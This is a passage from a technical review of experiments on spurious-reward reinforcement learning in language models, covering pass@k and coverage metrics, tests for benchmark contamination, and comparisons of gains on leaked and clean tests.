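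The method is also an awkward baseline for this dispute because it consists of one-shot RL and majority-vote rewards, two of the weak signals whose effect researchers are trying to explain. Wang and Heckel assume that these signals bring out ability the model already had. Testing that assumption requires a score from before the training. The score after training is still useful alongside it, as an estimate of how much a little training can improve performance. In one comparison, the whole procedure took only 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation.

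Majority voting can go badly wrong on unfamiliar tasks, though. On a test of clinical diagnosis, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers when Wang and Heckel used majority voting without the labelled question. The full method, which includes that question, raised the score of another small model, Gemma-3-1B, from 21.9% to 42.3%.

### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to sample $k$ answers to each question and count the questions with at least one correct answer. This estimate is noisy because each question contributes only a yes or a no.

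Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced a better estimator. They sample $n$ answers to each question, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ answers, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these choices contain no correct answer. Averaged over questions, the estimate is

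$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

Suppose 1 of 16 answers to a question is correct. For $k = 8$ the estimate is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{15}{8}}{\binom{16}{8}} = 1 - \frac{6435}{12870} = 0.5,$$

which makes sense because a random half of the answers has an even chance of including the correct one. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, because any $k$ of the $n$ independent answers are a fair sample of $k$ attempts.

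Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that estimating the success rate as 1/16 and calculating pass@8 as $1 - (15/16)^8 \approx 0.40$ gives a biased estimate, which tends to be too low. The formula is exact when the true success rate is known. For example, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a pass@16 of $1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator requires independent answers to the same prompt and an $n$ that is reasonably large relative to $k$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for values of $k$ up to 100. They also found that the best temperature depends on $k$. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied answers make it more likely that at least one is right. Sampling at a low temperature that suits pass@1 can therefore miss much of what a model can do.

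For training with GRPO and correct rewards, there is a natural choice of $k$: the number of rollouts in a group. If the success rate on a question is $p$ and the group has $G$ rollouts, the chance that the group contains both correct and wrong answers, and so provides a signal, is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

For difficult questions the last term is tiny, so the chance that a group provides a signal is almost exactly pass@$G$. With a 5% success rate and groups of 8, about 34% of groups provide a signal. Measuring pass@k at the temperature planned for training is a way to predict this share.

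The number of correct answers to each question shows whether GRPO has anything to learn from, which an average over questions can hide. A pass@8 of 50% could mean that the model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. It could also mean that the model solves each question on about 8% of attempts, so that half of all groups provide a signal.

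### Limits of pass@k

A model can get a high pass@k by guessing. On questions with four options, random guesses are right a quarter of the time, which gives a pass@16 of $1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99$. On such tests, pass@16 is almost useless as a measure of competence, and pass@1 is informative only where it exceeds 25%. Guessing works less well on questions with open-ended answers, but it can still succeed, especially when the answers are small whole numbers.

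The grader normally checks only the final answer, so a response with faulty reasoning can count as a success. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had got one AIME 2025 problem right this way, after seeing only part of the question. One accidental success has little effect on pass@1, but pass@k counts the problem as solved if any of the $k$ attempts succeeds. Someone has to read the reasoning in a sample of the correct responses to find out how common these accidental successes are.

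Researchers also haven't agreed on a value of $k$ or on the score above which a task counts as within competence. A model that solves a task in 1% of attempts has a pass@16 of 15% and a pass@256 of 92%, so the same task looks out of reach at $k = 16$ and easily within reach at $k = 256$. Haoze Wu and colleagues plot pass@k over a range of values of $k$ and set no threshold.

### Coverage

Learning theory has a counterpart to pass@k called coverage, which describes how much probability the base model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coefficient

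$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^\star$ is the best possible model under a given penalty for moving away from the base model. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the best model's probability for an answer to the base model's probability for the same answer. If the best model gives some answer a probability of 0.8 and the base model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 800. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must sample from the base model to get a good one.

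Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of answers an algorithm samples from the number whose reward it checks. They consider algorithms that can find answers only by sampling from the model. In the main case they discuss, such an algorithm must sample at least on the order of

$$\min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

answers, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The only way round this is to check the reward of a sizeable fraction of all possible answers. Their proof uses a single prompt with one good answer hidden among many. An algorithm can search through the possible parameters of the model, which takes exponentially long, or it can keep sampling from the base model until the good answer appears.

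Methods that deliberately seek out unfamiliar answers can learn from relatively few rewards even when coverage is poor, although nobody has shown that they can run efficiently in general. Online DPO, a common method that learns from whatever answers it samples, needs more rewards and more computation when coverage is poor. GRPO also relies on the answers it samples, so it probably has the same problem.

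The theorem is a worst-case result for a simplified model, similar to a language model in which training changes only the last layer. It supports one part of the competence hypothesis, that a model which already produces good answers needs little training to improve with correct rewards. Because the theorem assumes that rewards are correct on average, it gives no reason to expect random rewards to work.

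The coefficient depends on the single worst ratio, so one rare answer can make it enormous. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that is less sensitive to extremes:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\ y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

If $\pi$ is a solver that gives good answers, this measure is the share of its answers that are at least $N$ times less probable under the base model $\hat\pi$ than under $\pi$. Lower values are better. Suppose each question has one good answer, which the solver always gives. The base model gives that answer a probability of 5% on 70% of the questions and 0.1% on the other 30%. The solver's answer is therefore 20 times less probable under the base model in the first group and 1,000 times less probable in the second, so for $N = 100$ the measure is 0.3. The base model's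 pass@100 is about 99% on the first group and 10% on the second, or 72% overall. This is 28 points below the solver's 100%, close to the 30 points predicted from the measure.

*The Coverage Principle* proves that this relationship holds in general, up to constant factors, for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the best. When answers can be checked automatically, this method's success rate is pass@N. For GRPO, the paper notes only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Coverage also depends on probabilities that researchers usually can't observe, so pass@k remains the practical substitute. Pretraining loss is a poor substitute because, in the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the models' overall fit to the data kept improving during training while their coverage sometimes got worse.

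### What to run and report before training

1. Choose a prompt for the base model using questions outside the test set. Try the bare question, the chat template, a request for a boxed answer and a few worked examples, each at several temperatures.
2. Run the test with the best combination and a generous length limit, at least ten times on a test the size of AIME and three times on MATH-500. Report the mean, the standard deviation, the share of answers that hit the limit and the share in which the grader found no answer.
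3. Sample at least 64 answers to each question at the temperature planned for training. Report the number of correct answers to each question, pass@1, pass@k at the rollout group size and at one larger $k$, and the scores that guessing would give. Read some of the correct answers to see whether the reasoning supports them.
4. Write down the value of $k$ and the threshold that will count as competence.
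5. Publish the prompts, the grading code and the sampled answers, and commit to testing the trained model both with these settings and with the prompt and temperature that suit it best.

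## Testing whether the test questions were in the pretraining data

A high pass@k doesn't show whether the model worked out its correct answers or remembered them. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen2.5's pretraining data, so other researchers can't search it for test questions. They can instead check whether the model recites the questions, or test it on questions newer than its training data.

### Completing a question from its opening

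Mingqi Wu and colleagues cut off each test question after the first 80%, 60% or 40% of its text and give the model only that opening, without a chat template. The model continues the text by choosing its most probable token at each step. The team then measures the completion rate, which is the share of questions for which the model reproduces the missing text exactly, and the answer accuracy, which is the share of continuations that contain the correct final answer.

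One question in MATH-500 is about how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, then worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B completed the same opening as a different question, about divisors, and added five answer options that the original doesn't have.

The completion rates vary greatly between test sets:

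| Test set (questions) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AMC (83) | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math (272) | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
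| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

The opening of a test question can usually continue in many ways, so a model that completes the questions correctly more than half the time has almost certainly seen them before. Mathematical skill doesn't explain this well, because the same Qwen model can't complete questions from LiveMathBench. It also can't complete questions from Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, so a benchmark's age alone doesn't explain the pattern.

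The 80% column is less reliable than the other two. Both models completed a few AIME 2025 questions when only the last fifth was missing. The contest took place after their release, so they must have guessed those endings. The zeros are also uncertain. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% with no completions in 100 questions, and about 10% with none in 30.

Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4%. But Llama-3.1-8B answers only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly in the same set-up, so truncation could hardly lower its score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better control because it answers 43.6% of the complete questions correctly. On the truncated questions it scores 15.0%, about a third of its original score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps about three quarters of its own.

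A model that correctly answers a truncated question may have recalled the answer, or it may have remembered the question and then solved it, as Qwen may have done in the example above. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the questions it restores exactly at the same rate as complete ones, and no others, it would get about 0.546 × 72.2 ≈ 39% right. It actually gets 53.6% right, which could be because it also remembers answers, because near-exact restorations are good enough to solve, or because the questions it remembers are easier than average. Mingqi Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that it remembers full solutions, because the continuations often contain coherent reasoning and even Python code.

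The test gives strong evidence that Qwen2.5 saw MATH-500 questions in pretraining, but it doesn't show that a later gain in accuracy came from remembering them. One way to find out would be to compare the gain on questions the model can complete with the gain on those it can't. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduces the rest exactly for 273 of the 500 and fails on the other 227. If random rewards raised accuracy as much on the 227 as on the 273, leakage would be a less convincing explanation of the gain.

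*Spurious Rewards Paradox* runs the partial-question test before and after training with wrong-label rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 got no better at completing questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose sharply, but it showed weaker signs of recalling answers than Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. The paper suggests either that Qwen3-8B relies less on leaked questions or that training does less to activate its memory of them.

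### Leakage that the test misses

A model can fail the partial-question test even if it was trained on the questions. Mingqi Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models before and after post-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the questions exactly, but the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4%. Post-training can't remove questions from the pretraining data, but it probably makes the model less likely to continue a fragment. A low completion rate in a chat model is therefore weak evidence that its pretraining data didn't contain the questions.

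The rate also rose with model size, from 21.8% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to 32.0% for the 8-billion one and 43.6% for the 14-billion one. If the three were trained on similar data, the smaller models memorized less of it. This weakens the argument in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that if leakage were enough for random rewards to work, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B should benefit from them. A model of that size may recall far fewer of the questions than the 7-billion-parameter version.

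The completion rate also counts only exact wording. A model that read a MATH question only in Chinese translation or in paraphrase would probably not reproduce the English original, and a model that saw a list of contest answers without the questions probably wouldn't either. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper that uses a similar test, describes that test as precise but not exhaustive and recommends combining it with fresh questions and checks on the data's origin.

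Close variants of test questions are a harder problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models trained on benchmark problems with only the numbers changed. Such a model may recite the original question or a variant, and it has certainly practised the method. Whether this counts as leakage or competence depends partly on how those terms are defined.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such variants in the published training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the wording is different. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, and used a language model to judge the closest matches. Every problem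 in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. Developers usually clean their data by looking for shared runs of words or characters, but no single standard method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found.

The team then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half left out of training. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly didn't improve, but the test related to MuSR was so hard for Olmo 3 that it could hardly have shown a benefit.

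These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model and did not test models on MATH-500. They still complicate the choice between leakage and competence as explanations, because a model that has practised on variants of one test can solve new questions from that test and may do no better anywhere else.

### RandomCalculation

The fresh arithmetic problems of Mingqi Wu and colleagues come from a program, and the team calls the collection RandomCalculation. The program starts with the integers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with $i$ operations, it takes two shorter expressions that have $i-1$ operations between them and joins them with a random addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The team generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 operations. One with five operations is

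$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 = 8586.00036544592.$$

A model that answers 8586 has done nearly everything right, but an exact check would give it no reward. Under such a check the model would almost never earn a reward and training would be unstable, so the team used a graded one. For a model's answer $a$ and a correct answer $b$, the reward is

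$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first penalty depends on the absolute error and the second on the error relative to the size of the answer. An answer of 8586 earns about 0.9998. An answer of 8500 is off by 86, so it loses the full 0.5 for absolute error and another 0.005 for relative error, and earns 0.495. A model can therefore score close to 0.5 on a problem with a rough estimate.

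The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for validation each time. With the correct reward, the validation score rose steadily and passed the untrained model's best-of-16 score, which is its average when only the best of 16 answers to each problem counts. With random rewards, training was unstable. The model stayed near its starting score or made small gains on the five-step problems, and these gains largely disappeared on the ten-step problems. An inverted reward, which is high when the answer is bad, quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, but with correct rewards it never passed its own best-of-16 score.

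The team took these results as support for the leakage hypothesis, and attributed the small five-step gains to the model learning the answer format.

The team's own measurements support the objection that the RandomCalculation problems are too hard for the model. These problems require long chains of exact arithmetic, while MATH-500 mostly requires choosing a method and reaching a short answer. Without a chat template, Qwen2.5's performance peaks at three operations and then declines. The gains from random rewards fade between five and ten operations, which fits the objection as well as it fits the team's explanation about format.

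The team trained only on the five-step and ten-step sets, but the same program could provide a fairer test with shorter problems. Qwen2.5 is accurate on single operations and does relatively well on up to three, so random-reward training on these problems would test a skill the model already has, using questions that can't have leaked into its pretraining data. The problems would need to leave room for improvement, since a model that already answers nearly all of them can't gain much.

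The training questions changed along with the test. The models trained on ordinary mathematics problems in the MATH-500 experiments and on bare expressions in the RandomCalculation experiments. Mao and colleagues found that what the model reads during training can matter a great deal even when the rewards are random. They trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint on random tokens instead of questions, with coin-flip rewards, 32 times in each of two conditions. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on new arithmetic word problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The best of 32 runs is a poor guide to a typical run, but this model clearly could improve without seeing a real question during training.

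That experiment contradicts the general claim that spurious gains vanish once the test is clean, as do the large random-reward gains that the same team found early in OLMo 2's mid-training. The team generated 1,000 word problems from templates and held out 200 for testing, so the model can't have memorized a published answer key. But it had practised similar problems, because OLMo 2's mid-training data includes GSM8K's training questions and other material in that style. Mao and colleagues regard this familiarity as part of the ability they want to measure, and they acknowledge that using templates doesn't rule out that some of the problems appeared in the pretraining data. They also capped answers at 96 tokens, so part of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limit.

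### The 2025 contest questions

New questions from an existing contest resemble the old ones more closely than generated arithmetic does. AIME keeps the same format each year, but in Shao and colleagues' runs, the spurious rewards that added about 10 points on the 2024 edition changed the 2025 score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The partial-question test supports the leakage explanation here. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 4 of the 30 questions from 2024 correctly when it saw the whole question, and 4 when it saw only the first 40%. On the 2025 questions, it answered 5 correctly when it saw the whole question and none when it saw only the first 40%. These counts are small, but a model normally loses most of its score when most of the question is missing.

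The 2025 AIME questions are probably harder than the 2024 ones for models of this size. Averaged over 16 sampled answers per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.3% on the 2024 edition and 6.9% on the 2025 edition. Leakage could explain that difference, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also did better on 2024, with 5.4% against 0.4%, and the Llama base model couldn't restore any of the 2024 questions from their first 60%, which suggests it hadn't memorized them. If the 2025 questions are harder, the competence hypothesis also predicts smaller gains from spurious rewards on them, and the AIME comparison has a milder form of the same weakness as RandomCalculation.

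### Changing the rules of a known problem

Researchers can also rewrite an old question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with problems from MATH in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. For each problem, a language model identified the mathematical rule the solution depends on and replaced it with an invented one, which the new question states. In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. An answer counts as correct only if it follows the invented rule.

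The team tested two Qwen2.5 models it had trained on MATH with correct rewards. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones, and the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the example with the changed order of operations, the model ignored the new rule and used the usual order. Zihan Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recite knowledge instead of reasoning from the premises they are given.

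The result doesn't show that the models remembered particular questions. A habit of using the normal order of operations could cause the same mistake on a problem they had never seen. Unfamiliar rules also make a problem harder, and some of the altered problems may be faulty. Three doctoral students checked 50 of them and judged about 5% to be unsolvable. The experiment also didn't include spurious rewards. Changing only the numbers in a question would be a better test for leakage because the method and difficulty would stay nearly the same. If training with spurious rewards raised scores on the original questions but not on the renumbered ones, the difference would be hard to explain without memorization.

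### Random rewards as a leakage alarm

Some researchers use random-reward training to test for leakage. They reason that random rewards can't teach mathematics, so if a benchmark score rises, the training must have brought out remembered answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise states that random rewards should improve a benchmark score only if the model has certain kinds of contamination.

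The Allen Institute for AI applied the test to its own model in the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). For a set of reinforcement learning experiments on the base model, it filtered the training questions against both the pretraining data and the benchmarks. As a control, it trained the base model on the same questions with random rewards of 0 or 1. The benchmark scores stayed flat or fell, which the institute presents as evidence that the filtering had worked.

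Mao and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 checkpoints with random rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model from late in mid-training made large gains, even though these problems were very unlikely to have leaked into the training data. Treating gains from random rewards as a sign of leaked test questions would therefore have given a false positive. Olmo 3's developers may have seen no such gains in their own test because the benchmarks hadn't leaked, or because they were too hard for random rewards to help.

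A false alarm is possible because a spurious reward can bring out a skill as well as a memory. How much a gain should change one's mind depends on how often each would produce it:

$$\frac{P(\text{leak}\mid\text{gain})}{P(\text{no leak}\mid\text{gain})} = \frac{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{leak})}{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{no leak})}\times\frac{P(\text{leak})}{P(\text{no leak})}.$$

Suppose random rewards produced a gain on 60% of leaked tests and on 40% of clean tests that the model is fairly good at. A gain would multiply the odds of leakage by only 1.5, raising the probability from 50% to, say, 60%. If random rewards produced a gain on just 2% of clean tests that the model is bad at, and still on 60% of leaked ones, a gain would multiply the odds by 30. These rates are invented, and none of the studies here estimates the real ones. But the calculation shows that a gain from random rewards is better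 evidence of leakage when the model can't solve fresh problems of the same kind.

Training with spurious rewards can also fail to reveal a leaked test. Mingqi Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct this way and saw only marginal gains on MATH-500. Alibaba built that model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can recite more than half of the test from partial questions, so the Instruct model's pretraining data also included the leaked text. The Instruct model already scored above 80% and had less room to improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes another group's experiments in which training with random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. If half of all runs on a leaked test produced a gain, a single run would miss the leak half the time, and a developer would need five runs to reduce the chance of missing it to about 3%.

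If a random-reward run shows no sign of contamination, that result covers only the data the model had seen by that point. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data that the Allen Institute for AI used for reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 Instruct. A random-reward run on the base model couldn't have detected these copies, because they entered the training later. The developers have since fixed the error.

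Training with random rewards would be a more useful check for leakage if the model also took a second test made of new questions. Its pass@k before this training should be about the same on both tests. If random rewards repeatedly raised the score on the old test but not on the new one, leakage would be the likely cause. Similar gains on both would suggest that the model was already competent or had learned to format its answers better.

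## Varying competence and leakage separately

Haoze Wu and colleagues looked outside mathematics for tasks that a model does well but can't have memorized. They trained two models with correct rewards and with a range of weak signals, gave them eleven tests, and compared the gains on leaked tests with those on clean ones.

### Two models and eleven tests

The two models were Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. For each type of reward, the team trained each model once on mathematics problems and once on logic puzzles, for 300 steps per run. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that relaxes the upper clipping limit.

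The team measured pass@k before training and used a version of the partial-question method to look for leakage. They then sorted the tests into three classes:

| Class | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked, within competence | AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC 2023 | None |
| Clean, within competence | KOR-Bench Operation and Counterfactual | KOR-Bench Operation and Counterfactual |
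| Clean, outside competence | SynLogic, BBH, BBEH (a harder successor to BBH), KOR-Bench Puzzle, Logic and Cipher | The same six tests and the three mathematics tests |

The training puzzles came from *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 35 kinds of puzzle, including sudoku, ciphers and sums in which letters stand for digits. Programs generate most of the puzzles and check the answers, and settings such as grid size control the difficulty. Liu and colleagues made an easier version for 7-billion-parameter models, with about 16,000 training puzzles, by leaving out eight kinds on which their model of that size still scored zero after reinforcement learning with correct rewards.

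That omission affects one of the main conclusions of Haoze Wu and colleagues, that correct rewards keep working on tasks outside a model's competence. Given the size of their models, Wu and colleagues probably used the easier version. If so, Liu and colleagues had already removed the puzzles on which correct rewards fail. The result shows that correct rewards can teach a model some unfamiliar puzzles, but not how often they do.

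Each logic run produced one trained model, which was then evaluated on all eight logic tests. If that model improves on one test and not on another, the difference must come from the tests, because the model and its training are the same. But a lucky run can raise several scores at once, so gains on two tests after the same run are not independent results.

### New symbols and fictional worlds

The clean tests within the models' competence come from *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to measure how well a model applies a rule it has just read. The benchmark has five categories, each with 25 rules and 10 questions per rule.

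In the Operation category, each rule defines one or more mathematical symbols. One of them is

$$A \bigcirc B = (A + 3B) \times (A + B).$$

A question of this type might ask for 2 ○ 5, with the answer (2 + 15) × (2 + 5) = 119. Other rules use logarithms, derivatives, integrals or matrices. Operation is therefore mostly ordinary mathematics in unfamiliar notation, which may be why Qwen has a high pass@k on it.

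Ma and colleagues say that the Operation questions typically take one or two levels of reasoning. So if random rewards improved performance on them, that would not contradict the failure of random rewards on the much longer calculations in *Reasoning or Memorization?*.

In the Counterfactual category, the rule is a long description of a fictional world from a film, television series, anime or game. The questions are all multiple choice, and the correct answer in the story differs from the one in real life. The model's pretraining data may have included the same story, so this category is less independent of earlier knowledge than the Operation category.

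The dates are good evidence that the questions hadn't leaked. KOR-Bench appeared in October 2024, after the release of both models, so neither could have trained on the published benchmark. Haoze Wu and colleagues also checked with their version of the partial-question test. They counted exact matches and measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with or without gaps. Identical texts score 100. These are the results with 60% shown:

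| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | Qwen2.5-7B, exact matches, % | Llama-3.1-8B, similarity | Llama-3.1-8B, exact matches, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 21.2 | 40.6 | 3.8 |
| Operation | 24.3 | 0 | 18.3 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 20.0 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Cipher | 41.0 | 0 | 37.0 | 0 |

Similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own. Qwen's score on Cipher is about the same as Llama's on MATH-500, perhaps because cipher instructions repeat the same phrases, but Qwen never completed a Cipher prompt exactly. Exact matches are easier to interpret. Operation had none in 250 questions, so the true rate there is probably below about 1.2%.

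The zero for Counterfactual is weaker evidence against memorization because its prompts are much longer. Its rules average about 4,600 characters and its questions about 390, so if the team truncated the rules and question together, a model shown 80% of the prompt would still have had to reproduce around 1,000 characters exactly. For Operation, the last fifth of a rule and question is only about 45 characters, which a model that had memorized the text could easily complete.

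### Gains on clean and leaked tests

The next two tables show the starting score on five of the tests and the change after each type of training, in points. Entropy minimization rewards the model's confidence, as in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues. For Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training signal | MATH-500 (leaked, competent) | Operation (clean, competent) | Counterfactual (clean, competent) | SynLogic (clean, weak) | BBH (clean, weak) |
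|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training, % | 40.8 | 27.2 | 17.2 | 1.5 | 45.2 |
| Correct answers | +30.2 | +55.2 | +62.4 | +41.1 | +17.5 |
| Random | +16.7 | +26.4 | +13.6 | +8.7 | −12.5 |
| Wrong labels | +16.2 | +33.6 | −4.4 | −1.5 | −14.9 |
| Format | +14.5 | +10.0 | +4.4 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Majority vote | +28.6 | +29.2 | −0.9 | +1.3 | −11.6 |
| Entropy minimization | +30.0 | +40.0 | +10.0 | 0.0 | −7.7 |

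For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training signal | MATH-500 (clean, weak) | Operation (clean, competent) | Counterfactual (clean, competent) | SynLogic (clean, weak) | BBH (clean, weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training, % | 32.5 | 60.4 | 86.4 | 0.8 | 38.6 |
| Correct answers | +6.1 | +15.6 | +2.4 | +20.2 | +10.5 |
| Random | −5.7 | +8.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −6.5 |
| Wrong labels | −6.1 | +9.6 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −8.4 |
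| Format | −1.0 | +8.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Majority vote | +5.2 | +6.8 | −3.2 | +0.7 | −2.7 |
| Entropy minimization | +5.8 | +13.2 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −3.8 |

The Operation columns are the main evidence for the competence hypothesis. Random rewards added 26.4 points for Qwen, almost half of what correct rewards added, on questions that Qwen can't have memorized. They also added 8.8 points for Llama, which had gained little or nothing from spurious rewards on mathematics. If these gains are real, random rewards can work without leaked questions and on models other than Qwen.

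Training with correct rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic to 42.6%, close to the 44.4% that Liu and colleagues reached in their own run, so the model could learn these puzzles. But wrong labels, format rewards, majority votes and entropy minimization each left it within 1.5 points of its starting score, though the same four trained models had gained 10 to 40 points on Operation.

Llama's Counterfactual scores provide almost no evidence about the hypothesis. The model started at 86.4%, and even correct rewards added only 2.4 points, or six questions. Random rewards led to only two more correct answers, which Haoze Wu and colleagues count as an improvement.

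The MATH-500 gain may reflect very little new mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model only on logic puzzles, including sudoku and ciphers, with correct rewards, and it scored 71.8% on MATH-500. Haoze Wu and colleagues trained it on mathematics and got 71.0%. The evaluations weren't identical, but because the scores are so close, the model probably had most of the necessary mathematics already.

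### Training on one question

For one-shot RL, Haoze Wu and colleagues trained models on one question chosen with Wang and colleagues' selection method, on one random question, or on two random questions together. The mathematics scores below come from models trained on mathematics questions, and the others from models trained on logic puzzles. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | MATH-500 | Operation | Counterfactual | SynLogic |
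|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 40.8 | 27.2 | 17.2 | 1.5 |
| One random question | 58.7 | 60.4 | 36.8 | 0.8 |
| Two random questions | 63.0 | 67.2 | 56.8 | 2.4 |
| One selected question | 65.2 | 69.2 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Full training set | 71.0 | 82.4 | 79.6 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 32.5 | 60.4 | 86.4 | 0.8 |
| One random question | 30.5 | 73.6 | 85.6 | 0.8 |
| Two random questions | 33.1 | 70.0 | 86.4 | 0.8 |
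| One selected question | 30.3 | 69.2 | 88.8 | 0.8 |
| Full training set | 38.6 | 76.0 | 88.8 | 21.0 |

The gains again appear on Operation, and for Qwen on MATH-500 and Counterfactual, but not on SynLogic. Choosing the question carefully rather than at random made little difference.

In the selected logic puzzle, the model must find the missing digits in an equation, and Qwen solved it in none of its initial rollouts. To see what happens when a model sometimes succeeds, the team added two easier puzzles. In one, the model must sort words using an altered alphabet, which Qwen did correctly in 5 of 16 initial rollouts. In the other, it must find mistakes in a record of bracket matching, which Qwen did correctly in 1 of 16.

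Within a few dozen steps, both models solved the easier puzzles in most of their rollouts. They also improved on new puzzles of the same kind, but not on other kinds. Training on a single question can therefore improve a skill that the model already has in part. The lack of transfer between kinds of puzzle in these runs makes the large gains on Operation after training on one unrelated puzzle harder to explain.

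### Labels from the model's own votes

The team also ran test-time RL, the method of Zuo and colleagues, for 30 steps and recorded how often the majority answer among 16 was correct.

| Model and test | Score before, % | Score after, % | Majority correct before, % | Majority correct after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 55.6 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
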